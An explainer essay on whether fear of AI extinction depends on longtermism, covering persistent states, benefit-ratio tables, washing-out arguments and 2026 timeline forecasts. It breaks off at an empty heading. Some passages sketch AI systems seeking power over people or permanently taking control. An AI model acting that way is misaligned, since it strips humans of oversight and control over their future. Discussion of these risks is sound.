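# Whether concern about AI extinction risk depends on longtermism

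## What the two ideas claim and how they came to be paired

Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority of our time. Concern about AI extinction risk is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence has a serious chance of killing every human being, possibly within a decade or two. Many people hold both views. The two ideas developed among the same philosophers, funders and forum writers, most of them attached to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money or effort does the most good. Whether either idea depends on the other matters in practice, because if concern about AI depends on longtermism, people who care mainly about those alive today can reject both.

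In August 2023, Sanjay (2023) asked in *How many people are neartermist and have high P(doom)?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, why people so rarely hold one of the two ideas without the other. Sanjay argued that much of the philosophical case for longtermism does not depend on what happens with AI in the coming decades. Some people reject longtermism on purely philosophical grounds, which have no bearing on whether an AI will kill anyone. So there should be plenty of neartermists (people who set priorities by effects on those alive now or soon to be, without giving the far future decisive weight) who are as frightened of AI as anyone else. Sanjay also expected "doomers" to hold the philosophical objections just as often as neartermists do. That expectation is too strong, since neartermists are in large part the people who hold those objections.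 If the two beliefs were unrelated, doomers should hold the objections about as often as the community as a whole. Even with this correction, it is still puzzling that so few doomers are neartermists.

### Longtermism and its assumptions

The philosopher William MacAskill, whose 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* brought longtermism to a wide readership, distinguishes two strengths of the view. According to longtermism, protecting future generations is *a* key moral priority; according to strong longtermism, it is *the* key one. He drew this distinction in a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) that longtermism was a poor way to promote concern about existential risk. MacAskill preferred to promote the weaker claim, partly because he was more confident of it and partly because he thought the two recommend the same actions most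 of the time.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) are more exact in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They define "the far future" as everything after some surprisingly distant date, say 100 years from the moment of decision. Their main thesis is that in the most important decisions people now face, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and most of its benefit, by a wide margin, comes after the 100-year mark. Such decisions include how a society should spend money it could spend on anything and what career a person should choose. The thesis is about how good the options are, and they argue separately that it carries over to what people ought to do.

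The case depends on how many lives the future could hold. In the smallest scenario that Greaves and MacAskill tabulate, humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, which gives 10⁴ centuries at 10¹⁰ lives per century, or 10¹⁴ future lives. In the largest, digital minds fill the Milky Way and the figure is 10⁴⁵. They compare this with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for around $4,000, so a billion dollars of bednets saves about 250,000 people. In the smallest scenario, a billion dollars spent on preventing extinction would match that if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in 400 million.

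Someone still has to find a way to change the probability at all by spending the billion. Longtermism therefore depends on two empirical conditions. The future has to be big, and people today have to be able to change it for the better, which writers on the subject call tractability. Neither condition is specific to AI, so the argument would apply equally well to a large asteroid on course for Earth.

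Most philosophical opponents reject the moral part, and Sanjay named two of their reasons. One is a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, if nobody is born after 2100, that is bad for no one, so the 10¹⁴ missing lives don't count. The opposing, impersonal view is that a future with more good lives is better even if no one alive now gains. Derek Parfit gave the best-known illustration in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war, but he saw it between the two wars, because only the second prevents all later human history.

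The other reason is discounting. Economists discount future benefits for several reasons, for instance because later generations may be richer. A *pure* discount rate instead gives a later life less weight simply because it is later. Even a small pure rate defeats the case for longtermism, because at 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today.

Neither objection makes it much less bad for a machine to kill everyone in ten years. On a person-affecting view, the victims are eight billion existing people, who count in full. At a 1% discount rate, their deaths still weigh about nine tenths of what they would weigh today. The objections also give no reason to think such a machine is less likely. In this sense, Sanjay was right that longtermism is mainly a moral idea and concern about AI extinction risk is mainly an empirical one, because a person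 could settle every question in population ethics without learning anything more about whether AI is dangerous.

Matthew Yglesias made the same point in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, a 2022 column in the newsletter Slow Boring. Suppose the staff of a bednet programme discovered a new malaria parasite that was very likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now living. They would have to persuade everyone else that the parasite was real, but they would not have to convert anyone to the outlook that had led them to work on bednets. Yglesias saw AI as a similar case, in which the factual claim is highly contentious but hardly anyone who accepted it would dispute the moral conclusion. The comparison works best when the danger is "very likely", and it leaves open how much effort a less certain danger deserves compared with other causes of death.

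### What counts as doom

Extinction risk is the probability that all humans die. An existential catastrophe is any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, but also permanent tyranny, or AI systems taking permanent control while keeping some humans alive. It also includes lock-in, in which values, institutions or power become fixed in a form that later generations cannot change.

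The two terms sound alike and people often swap them, which causes trouble here because the moral views differ in the same cases where the categories differ. Suppose AI systems gently and permanently take control of the future from humans, while everyone now alive lives out a comfortable life. A longtermist may consider this nearly as bad as extinction, while someone with a person-affecting view might see only a modest loss. A plague that kills nine in ten people and leaves the survivors to rebuild would be about as bad as anything could be for those alive, but possibly not an existential catastrophe.

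The term "existential risk" also causes confusion about timing, because it refers to a long-term loss but the event that causes the loss may happen soon. An AI catastrophe in 2035 would be in the near future by Greaves and MacAskill's 100-year cut-off, but its greatest harm, if they are right about value, would be in the far future. So a longtermist has no special reason to worry about distant dangers over imminent ones.

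The slang term p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or something comparably bad, is vague in the same way. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill us all within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that unless the AI companies slow down substantially, humans will probably lose control and misaligned AIs (systems with goals their makers did not intend) will be running things, but that he did not think everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Most people would call that a high p(doom), but it is not the same as a high probability of extinction.

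### Four ways of being bundled

People who remark that longtermism and fear of AI come as a bundle could mean any of four things.

1. The same people hold both. Surveys and history can settle this, and it would be true even if everyone had simply picked up both ideas from one reading list.
2. One is evidence for the other. A high risk from AI in the near future might make longtermism more credible, for example, by giving people today a way to affect the far future, as one reply to Sanjay argued.
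3. One logically entails the other, so that anyone who accepted the first and denied the second would contradict themselves.
4. Ranking one first requires the other. A person might think AI risk serious on any moral view, and still have to count future people before it beats malaria or factory farming as a use of the next million dollars.

Entailment is easy to rule out, because a person can consistently hold either idea without the other. A parent who has never thought about the year 3000 can believe that AI has an even chance of killing her children, and a longtermist can believe that AI will turn out to be harmless and devote a career to preventing engineered pandemics.

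The other three need more care, because people arguing about the pairing often shift from one to another. The parasite story shows that concern about AI does not depend on longtermism, but readers can easily take it to show that the *ranking* does not either. Some critics conclude that the pairing is an ideology because many of the same people hold both beliefs, but one would also expect that overlap if one belief were good evidence for the other.

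### How one community came to hold both

The moral idea came first. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how many people could live if humanity settled other star systems, and concluded that for a utilitarian, securing that future matters far more than reaching it quickly. By his reasoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying settlement by more than ten million years. The argument does not depend on AI. Greaves and MacAskill count it as a forerunner of their own, along with a 2013 dissertation by Nick Beckstead, which reached a similar conclusion from somewhat broader assumptions.

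Bostrom then made the case for AI risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). Most of the book explains how a system much more capable than people might come about, why its goals could be almost anything, and why it might gain enough power to pursue them against human resistance. A reader can follow these arguments without a view on the value of unborn people. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) combined the two ideas, with a moral case for safeguarding humanity's potential and a table of risks. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at one in ten, by far the largest of the risks he listed.

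Money and career advice followed a similar path. As Yglesias tells it, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set out to help people find cost-effective charities. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funded their work and then broadened it to larger causes, which came to include existential risk. That is how the researcher Ajeya Cotra came to be paid to forecast AI. Alexander mentions other funds named for the long-term future, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund, which Beckstead led until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. Alexander also noticed that the names had little to do with the grants, since the funds' typical biosecurity project aimed to prevent a pandemic in the next 10 to 30 years.

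In his 2022 reply to Alexander, MacAskill said he thought the median person working on existential risk attributed the large majority of it to AI. So in practice, someone who came to existential risk through longtermism soon came to focus on AI. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill helped found, had long recommended work on existential risks. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go safely. It gave as a reason that companies might build AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, by 2030, an argument from timing that a neartermist could accept.

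This history partly answers Sanjay. A student who joined a university effective altruism group in 2019 would have heard the astronomical numbers and the AI arguments from the same people in the same term, and could then have applied to the same funds to act on either. That would produce a strong correlation even if neither idea supported the other, though it doesn't rule out that they do.

### Risk and timing, in 2022 and at the end of 2026

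Much of the writing on this question dates from 2022 and uses timelines that are now outdated. Alexander relied on a 2020 report in which Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He concluded that readers under about 50 might themselves die because of it. By the time Yglesias wrote his column later in 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040.

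Forecast dates have since moved much closer. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), Patel says that he expects superintelligence by 2030. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes his definition of superintelligence as AIs "at least as good as the best human experts in every field". The same month, Patel hosted the debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo put the chance that AIs would be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%.

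They differed mainly over a feedback loop in which AIs improve AI research, using a fixed stock of computing power more and more efficiently, so that years of progress arrive in months. Erdil thought the evidence for it was too thin to warrant high confidence. The futurist Ramez Naam is even more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. By contrast, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could potentially take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up, *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Mowshowitz himself put the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half.

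Erdil, the more cautious side in a 2026 debate, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. That is about a decade earlier than the date for drastic change in Cotra's 2020 report, which was considered alarming at the time, though the two milestones are not identical. Even on Erdil's timeline, most people alive today would live to see full automation.

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive don't give the probability of dying from it, and Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how well future AIs will treat people. The most widely discussed recent estimate of extinction risk comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend). In September 2026 Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, as CBS News reported in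 *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. According to the same report, he wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He judged current models low-risk, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. Ord's estimate of one in ten is similar, but it covered a century and every kind of existential catastrophe. If both risks are spread evenly over the years, Hubinger's annual risk of extinction alone is at least ten times Ord's annual risk of any existential catastrophe.

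People disagree about how much weight such a number deserves. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that journalists and the public hear "10%" from an alignment lead and take it for an expert estimate, when nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. That is a fair description of where the number comes from, but it does not favour a low figure over a high one, since a confident 0.1% would have no better record behind it. The dispute is entirely about evidence, so neither side depends on a view about the moral weight of people in the far future.

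Hubinger was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, whose post about it drew more than 170 million views. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that the musician Sheryl Crow then mentioned Coxon on Instagram, and the celebrity news site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. It seems unlikely that many in this new audience came to the subject through "Astronomical Waste". Coxon himself accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

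## The view that near-term AI risk strengthens the case for longtermism

Someone who becomes convinced that AI could kill everyone within ten years may have a new reason to become a longtermist, even though they have learned nothing about how much people in the year 5000 matter. Longtermism is partly a claim about what people today can do, and reducing a large near-term danger may be one of the few ways they can affect the distant future.

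### Why a vast future is not enough

*Longtermism*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, rests its case on three premises, which are that future lives matter, that there could be a vast number of them, and that we can predictably improve them (tractability). The first two can be true when the third is false. Suppose that 10¹⁴ people will live after us and that nothing anyone does now will make a predictable difference to them. They would still matter, but nobody would have a reason to spend money on them that could go to fighting malaria. A LessWrong post, *we can make the future a million years from now go better*, likewise argues that the first two claims in its own version have no practical importance without the third.

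The argument requires a predictable effect on the far future, because almost any action changes the far future somehow. A person who goes shopping today delays a few strangers, which may alter when they have children and therefore which children they have. After some centuries, the whole population could consist of different people. But the shopper has no idea whether those people will be better or worse off, so the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Greaves and MacAskill accept this for everyday choices. They think funding AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to suppose the work is as likely to make AI more dangerous as to make it safer.

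They also consider would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who could have cared about the 21st century as much as anyone now cares about the 31st. Perhaps the best thing they could have done was to bring the scientific and industrial revolutions forward, but that would not have occurred to them. They might have backed the spread of Christianity instead, possibly by violence. Greaves and MacAskill raise this as an objection to their own view, since people today may be missing something just as large. The example also shows that longtermism could have been false in 1300 and true in 2026 without any change in ethics, because a key priority *of our time* has to be something that people in our time can act on. If the word were reserved for the moral claim alone, no fact about AI would count for or against it.

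### Washing out

The main reason to doubt that present actions can predictably influence the far future is that effects tend to fade. Greaves and MacAskill use the term "washing-out hypothesis" for the claim that the expected difference between two actions shrinks so fast over time that their near-future effects matter most. They agree that this is true of some decisions.

In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes two ways an action's long-run effects can add little to its expected value. In the first, which he calls rapid diminution, very large lasting effects are possible, but their probability falls faster than their size grows. Suppose an action's long-run effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives. The chance of an effect worth more than fifty lives is then below one in a million, and the chance of one worth a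 trillion lives is too small to contribute anything to the expected value. The second is cancellation, for which Thorstad reserves the term "washing out". A driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into her chief opponent. When people know very little about an action's long-run results, they should give similar weight to good and bad ones, so the expected value is near zero. Thorstad points out that it is still hard to say whether Rome's destruction of Carthage was good or bad for us.

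Some of Thorstad's evidence for rapid diminution comes from economists who look for historical events with lasting effects. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least bombed areas half a century later. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. A few effects seem to have lasted much longer, such as lower social trust in the African regions that the slave trade hit hardest. He replies that many of these findings are disputed, that they are rare, and that most of the events did harm or good at the time that was comparable to their lasting effects.

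These studies are good evidence that societies recover from severe damage, but weaker evidence about extinction, because every city in them had survivors or neighbours who could move in.

### How persistent states escape it

Greaves and MacAskill generalize that exception. They define a persistent state as a set of possible momentary conditions of the world such that, once the world is in one of them, it can be expected to stay within the set for an extremely long time. Suppose there are two or more persistent states, one much better than another, and the world is in neither but could soon settle into either. If something people can do today shifts the odds towards the better one, the effect of that action lasts as long as the state does, and nobody has to trace its consequences through the centuries in between.

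Extinction is highly persistent, since humanity is not going to evolve a second time. Humanity's survival has to be persistent too, or preventing a catastrophe would only postpone extinction. Greaves and MacAskill think it is, because they expect humanity to last a very long time on average. The persistence of survival is more open to doubt than that of extinction, and both Thorstad and the philosopher Christian Tarsney have built models of how much depends on it.

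The recipe persuades even some sceptics that effects on the far future can sometimes determine which option is best. Thorstad argues that longtermism holds for far fewer decisions than its supporters think, but he grants that it may have held when the US Congress funded a survey of dangerous asteroids in the 1990s. Using a population estimate near the bottom of the published range, he puts the survey's cost at about $7 per expected future life, if a warning would let people prevent extinction. If a warning gave them only a one in a thousand chance of preventing it, the cost would be about $7,000 per life, similar to that of the best global health charities.

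In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Eric Schwitzgebel does not accept that extinction is an exception, at least over a billion years or more. He thinks nobody can justifiably say whether even nuclear war or human extinction would do more harm than good over that long. To show how easy it is to argue either way, he supposes that a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but that it frightens the survivors into cutting later extinction risk from 2% a century to 1.9%. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. He uses the example to show that longtermist calculations also attach numbers to a story, not to recommend starting a war.

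The comparison seems a little unfair to the longtermists. The war helps only if the survivors learn the right lesson and remember it for 10,000 years, whereas extinction permanently ends human life no matter what anyone learns. But Schwitzgebel is right that the last step, from "humanity survives" to "the next billion years go better", is a guess. He is happy to plan several hundred years ahead, perhaps a thousand, and thinks AI risk is worth taking seriously on that scale.

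### What a hundred dollars buys

To show that persistent states make a practical difference, Greaves and MacAskill must compare far-future benefits with the best that money can do in the near future. Their condition, called the benefit ratio, holds when the largest expected far-future benefit that a decision-maker can get, without doing net harm in the near future, is many times the largest expected near-future benefit. They prove that their version of strong longtermism follows from this condition if we set aside options that do net harm in the near future. Because the condition compares only the best options for each period, one good enough way of helping the far future can satisfy it.

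Their near-future benchmark is the cost of saving a life with bednets, about $4,000, or 0.025 lives saved per $100. They treat that rate as a rough upper limit, though they allow that something more speculative might do better. They estimate the far-future benefit by multiplying the expected number of future lives by the probability of the catastrophe and by the share of that probability that the money removes.

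For the first number, Greaves and MacAskill use an average over all the ways the future might go, so the largest scenarios dominate it. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² lives. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they regard as too low. They also repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, the tally if there is no chance of space settlement or digital minds.

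The other two numbers differ by cause. For a pandemic that ends humanity, they use published estimates to derive a risk of about 1 in 22,000 over the next century, and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by 1%. The remaining risk of a collision with an asteroid wider than 10 kilometres is about 1 in 150 million over a century, and finding nearly all the undetected ones would cost at most $1.2 billion. For AI, they assume that a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction has a 0.1% chance of happening this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The table gives the results as expected lives per $100.

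| Spending | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid survey, already carried out | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Health systems, against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-future benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

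In the first two columns, everything beats bednets. In the last column, the completed asteroid survey beats them by a factor of two, pandemic work falls just short, and further asteroid work falls far short. Only AI is still clearly ahead, by a factor of 4,000. So for a reader who won't count on galactic settlement or conscious computers, this argument for longtermism depends almost entirely on AI.

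The AI row also has the weakest evidence. The asteroid figures rest partly on telescope surveys, while Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures. They started from surveys of expert opinion, including one of 352 AI researchers whose median answer was 5%, and cut the probability to 0.1% to be conservative. They made their own estimate that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes. At the time, the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it, and they say this neglect is crucial to their argument. The field is larger now, so the next billion dollars should achieve less.

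Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which the AI figures are too low for the case to succeed. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, the risk from AI is only 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 saves 0.001 lives, fewer than it would save if spent on bednets. They call this combination of beliefs unreasonable, though they admit that the matter is contentious. The case can also hold with a shorter future. Someone who shares Schwitzgebel's doubts and counts only the next thousand years, at ten billion lives a century, has about 10¹¹ lives to protect. At the rates in the table, $100 spent on AI would then save 0.1 lives, four times the benchmark.

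Greaves and MacAskill have a fallback for readers who reject all these figures. A society could pay for research into what would help the far future, or invest its money until a good opportunity appears. This makes the argument hard to defeat on grounds of tractability, because a critic would have to show both that every present option has a negligible expected effect and that a better one will almost certainly never appear. But Thorstad notes that the value of the fallback depends on how likely research is to find such an option.

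### From a high AI risk to longtermism

Sanjay asked how many people combine neartermism with a high p(doom). The same day, a forum user called Ardenlk replied with an argument for longtermism that starts from a high AI risk.

1. Longtermism requires that people can affect the long-term future in expectation, because nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.
2. Reducing extinction risk in the coming decades or century may be the only way to do this, or the most tractable one, because other effects on the far future are too complicated to predict.
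3. If extinction risk is high, especially from a single source in the near future, it is plausibly easier to reduce.
4. So a belief that extinction risk is high, especially from a single near source, might reasonably increase someone's belief in longtermism.
5. To think that AI risk is high in the near future is to think that extinction risk is high from roughly a single source.
6. So thinking that AI risk is high in the near future is a reason to believe longtermism.

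On this view, AI risk is evidence for longtermism but does not entail it. Suppose, for illustration, that Maria is certain the future could be vast, 60% confident in the moral part of longtermism, and 30% confident that anyone can predictably change the far future. If the two doubts are independent, she should be 18% confident in longtermism (0.6 × 0.3). If reading about AI then raises her confidence that people can predictably change the far future to 80%, her confidence in longtermism should rise to 48% (0.6 × 0.8). More reading about AI could not raise it above 60%, her confidence in the moral part, and it would have stayed at zero if she had been certain that the moral part was false.

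Hayden Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, distinguishes two groups of people who deny longtermism. Some deny it on normative grounds and would still deny it if the future were larger or easier to influence. Others deny it because of what they believe the facts are. Ardenlk's argument can persuade only the second group. Michael Wiebe, another commenter under Sanjay's post, thought that non-longtermists usually belong to this group, doubting that the long-term future is tractable rather than holding person-affecting views or discounting the future. He offered no data, but if he was right, it is less puzzling that so few doomers are neartermists, because people who came to fear AI would have lost their main objection to longtermism.

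Ardenlk singled out the third premise as "questionable but far from crazy". It depends on whether $1 billion would still remove the same share of the risk if the risk were higher. If so, the calculation behind the table makes the benefit proportional to the risk. Raising the AI risk from 0.1% to 10%, which Evan Hubinger gave as a lower bound for the next decade, would raise the last column's figure from 100 lives per $100 to 10,000. A higher risk also lowers the expected number of future people, but not by enough to matter much, since even a 50% chance that there will be none only halves that number.

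However, the share may not stay the same. A person may think the risk is high because aligning AI is extremely hard or because companies will not slow down, and those are also reasons to expect each billion dollars to achieve less. If extinction is certain whatever anyone does, money cannot reduce the risk. In a comment on Sanjay's post, Emre Kaplan said that some people who find AI alignment almost impossible ought to work on neartermist causes instead, but that he had never seen anyone do so. Another commenter put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% to 5% over 30 years but suspected that most technical safety work speeds AI up, and so might bring extinction closer.

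Even if the third premise is true, it changes the conclusion only for some people. Anyone who accepts the figures in the table already has a strong case for longtermism at a risk of 0.1%, and a higher risk only strengthens it. The level of risk matters much more to someone who doubts that money can do much to reduce it. Suppose that $1 billion would remove just 0.001% of the risk from AI, and that there are 10¹⁴ lives to come. At a risk of 0.01%, spending $100 would save 0.01 lives in expectation, fewer than spending it on bednets. At a risk of 10%, it would save 10 lives, 400 times as many as bednets would.

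The second premise has more support among longtermists. 80,000 Hours describes preventing extinction as perhaps the clearest way to have a long-term impact, and is generally less confident in attempts to improve the quality of a future that people will have anyway. But the premise conflicts with Greaves and MacAskill's view of AI as mainly a choice between better and worse futures that would both contain many beings. If there are many ways to help the far future, longtermism is easier to defend but depends less on AI, so news about AI risk is weaker evidence for or against longtermism.

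### How much longtermism this supports

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) accept the standard argument from technological risks for the sake of discussion and ask how much it establishes. They answer that it establishes minimal longtermism, the view that it is extremely important, for reasons concerning the far future, that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technologies such as AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Many longtermists hold a much broader view, which Greaves and Tarsney call expansive longtermism. The two views differ on how many kinds of action help the far future, how many decisions should depend on it, and how much money should go towards improving it.

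Minimal longtermism is compatible with only one kind of action being useful, work aimed fairly directly at technological risks, while expansive longtermism holds that a very wide variety of actions are. Greaves and Tarsney find that most other proposals have a "strong air of intractability", because the effects of any action are harder to predict the further ahead one looks. Extinction is an exception because it is so clear why it would last. They name a couple of other exceptions, including investing money for future philanthropists and settling space, but think that the case for most of the remaining proposals depends heavily on subjective guesses.

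The standard argument also covers only a few decisions. A foundation can move its grants from bednets to AI safety. A transport minister who tried to do the same with the bus budget would be blocked by higher authorities or the courts, and someone choosing breakfast has no option comparable to a nuclear arms treaty. On the expansive view, effects on the far future still determine the best option in nearly all of these choices. A more expensive breakfast leaves less to save, which very slightly slows economic growth. Slower growth must make the far future either better or worse, and with enough lives at stake, even a tiny effect could outweigh the taste of the food. Greaves and Tarsney consider this argument suggestive but inconclusive. It works only if the stakes are so enormous that they still outweigh other considerations after a long chain of weak and uncertain effects.

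The remaining difference is how much spending each view would justify. Minimal longtermism could stop being true once the world spent, say, 2% of its GDP on technological risks, because the best opportunities would be used up. Expansive longtermism would still be true even after the world spent more than 50% of GDP on the far future. To show how wide the uncertainty is, Greaves and Tarsney assume that returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of spending buys the same improvement, and that the world now spends 0.001% of GDP, about $1 billion a year, on existential risk. The best level of spending is then below 1% of GDP if an extra dollar there does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, and about 71% if it does 10,000 times as much good.

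Greaves and MacAskill's AI figure for their smallest population was 4,000 times the bednet benchmark. If bednets and cash for the very poor are equally good, the same calculation implies spending about half of world GDP. That would put their most cautious estimate close to the expansive view, which is hard to believe. More likely, returns fall faster than the formula assumes, or $1 billion removes much less than 1% of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill say they are not sure strong longtermism would still be true if 10% of world GDP already went to the best long-term work.

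Ardenlk's argument supports the minimal view. Its second premise is that preventing extinction may be the only way to improve the far future, so anyone persuaded by it has a reason to fund work on AI risk but no new reason to consider the far future in ordinary decisions, such as planning a bus route. "Longtermism" may therefore not be a useful name for the conclusion. Greaves and Tarsney argue that if reducing technological risks is the only way to improve the far future significantly, it is just as true, and more informative, to say that those risks are what matters most about our actions today. The broader word can mislead funders because it groups very valuable work with many hopeless projects that also aim to improve the far future. They credit Alexander and Yglesias, among others, with the idea of talking about existential risk instead, and note that such writers often assume that reducing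 technological risks is the only way, or the most important way, to improve the far future.

Naming the risks leaves out the reason for reducing them. Minimal longtermism is a claim about what matters for the sake of the far future, while a parent worried about her children could want the same AI safety research for their sake. The longtermist and the parent would agree on spending the first million dollars, but they might disagree a good deal about whether to add another billion once large sums had already been spent.

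## The view that AI risk matters even if only people alive today count

Parents can worry about AI for their children's sake without an argument about the far future. In 2022, two writers in effective altruism asked their colleagues to stop using that argument with such people. One of them, Scott Alexander, proposed in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* telling people under about 50 that "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". The usual pitch at the time began by asking whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as the listener does. Alexander thought his version would move the discussion to the question that most needed settling, whether there is a high chance that we all die soon.

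### The short argument

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, made the same argument with numbers in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022). He proposed that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that pandemics, natural or engineered, have at least a 0.1% chance of doing so. He argued that, on most reasonable moral views, anyone who accepts these two claims has enough reason to do most of what effective altruists recommend. His own estimate for AI was 10% to 20%.

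He based the AI figure entirely on what AI might do. Evolution produced human intelligence by a very inefficient process, under tight limits on energy and head size, so engineers can probably do better. Gorillas survive mainly because humans want them to, and humans could come to depend on a more intelligent system in the same way. A system that plans well and understands what it could gain from power over people may also have reasons to seek that power. Nanda called the two claims "really weird" and thought newcomers were right to be sceptical of them.

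Nanda holds the combination of views that Sanjay looked for a year later. He is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the most total well-being) and vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views. He gives people alive now somewhat more weight than people in the near future, and much more than people in the distant future. He still worked full-time on AI safety, and thought his disagreements with longtermists barely affected what he should do.

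The disagreements do affect which disasters count. Nanda pointed out that literal extinction is a high bar, because a disaster would have to kill even Australian farmers and the crews of nuclear submarines. He cared much less than a longtermist would about whether such people survived, and he thought the collapse of civilisation was bad enough to spend a career preventing. Someone who counts only people alive today therefore has a wider range of disasters to worry about, and the total probability that one of them happens is higher.

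A large risk alone is not enough to justify working on it. In the comments on the forum version of Nanda's post, one participant thought it "totally sufficient" that a problem with a 1% chance of causing extinction had fewer than 500 people working on it. Another replied that you also need a good plan for lowering the 1%, and that many people in AI and biosecurity believe careless work will raise it.

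Concern for one's own survival is also a weak reason to donate. If the risk is 1%, and money reduces it at the rate Greaves and MacAskill assumed, a $1,000 donation lowers the donor's own chance of dying by one in ten billion. American regulators value a life at around $10 million, so that reduction would be worth about a tenth of a cent to her. But the donation lowers the risk for all eight billion people alive, which saves 0.8 lives in expectation. The short argument therefore still depends on altruism, but only toward people who already exist.

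### Whether the two outlooks differ in practice

Alexander also claimed that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely reach different practical conclusions. He could think of projects that only a longtermist would fund, such as adding 0.01% a year to economic growth so that it compounds over many centuries, or gradually shifting a civilisation's values. But he rarely saw longtermists working on these unless there were nearer-term benefits too. Most of them expected AI to either end or transform civilisation within 100 years and worked on influencing which would happen, as would someone planning only for the next 100 years.

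Alexander had to invent a case in which longtermists and short-termists would disagree. The choice is between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and having a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to a short-termist, but a longtermist would much rather try to prevent the war. Alexander considered the example artificial because nobody can end poverty for a billion people with certainty.

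His second calculation used more realistic stakes. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which the best global health charities could save for about $30 million. He doubted that longtermists were really asking for $30 million to reduce the risk by so little, since that much money could probably do much better. His argument depends on that assumption, because if $30 million couldn't do better, the two outlooks would disagree about whether to spend it.

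MacAskill, replying to Alexander, said that longtermism and concern for people alive today might agree at present, though he didn't think so, and that any agreement was "very fragile". It could end if more money used up the best opportunities or if new evidence emerged. If AI progress slowed, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives might lose interest. Others might decide that aligned AI would do so much for the present generation that the risk was worth taking, and become accelerationists. He compared this to telling people to eat less meat for their health, which may lead them to swap beef for chicken. He also worried that AI could lock in poor values without killing anyone, a risk that a campaign about survival would miss.

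AI progress has not slowed so far, and MacAskill's other worries don't depend on timing. But he did not dispute the short argument itself, and he wrote that a sane world would be doing far better on global catastrophic risk even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

### What a government should pay

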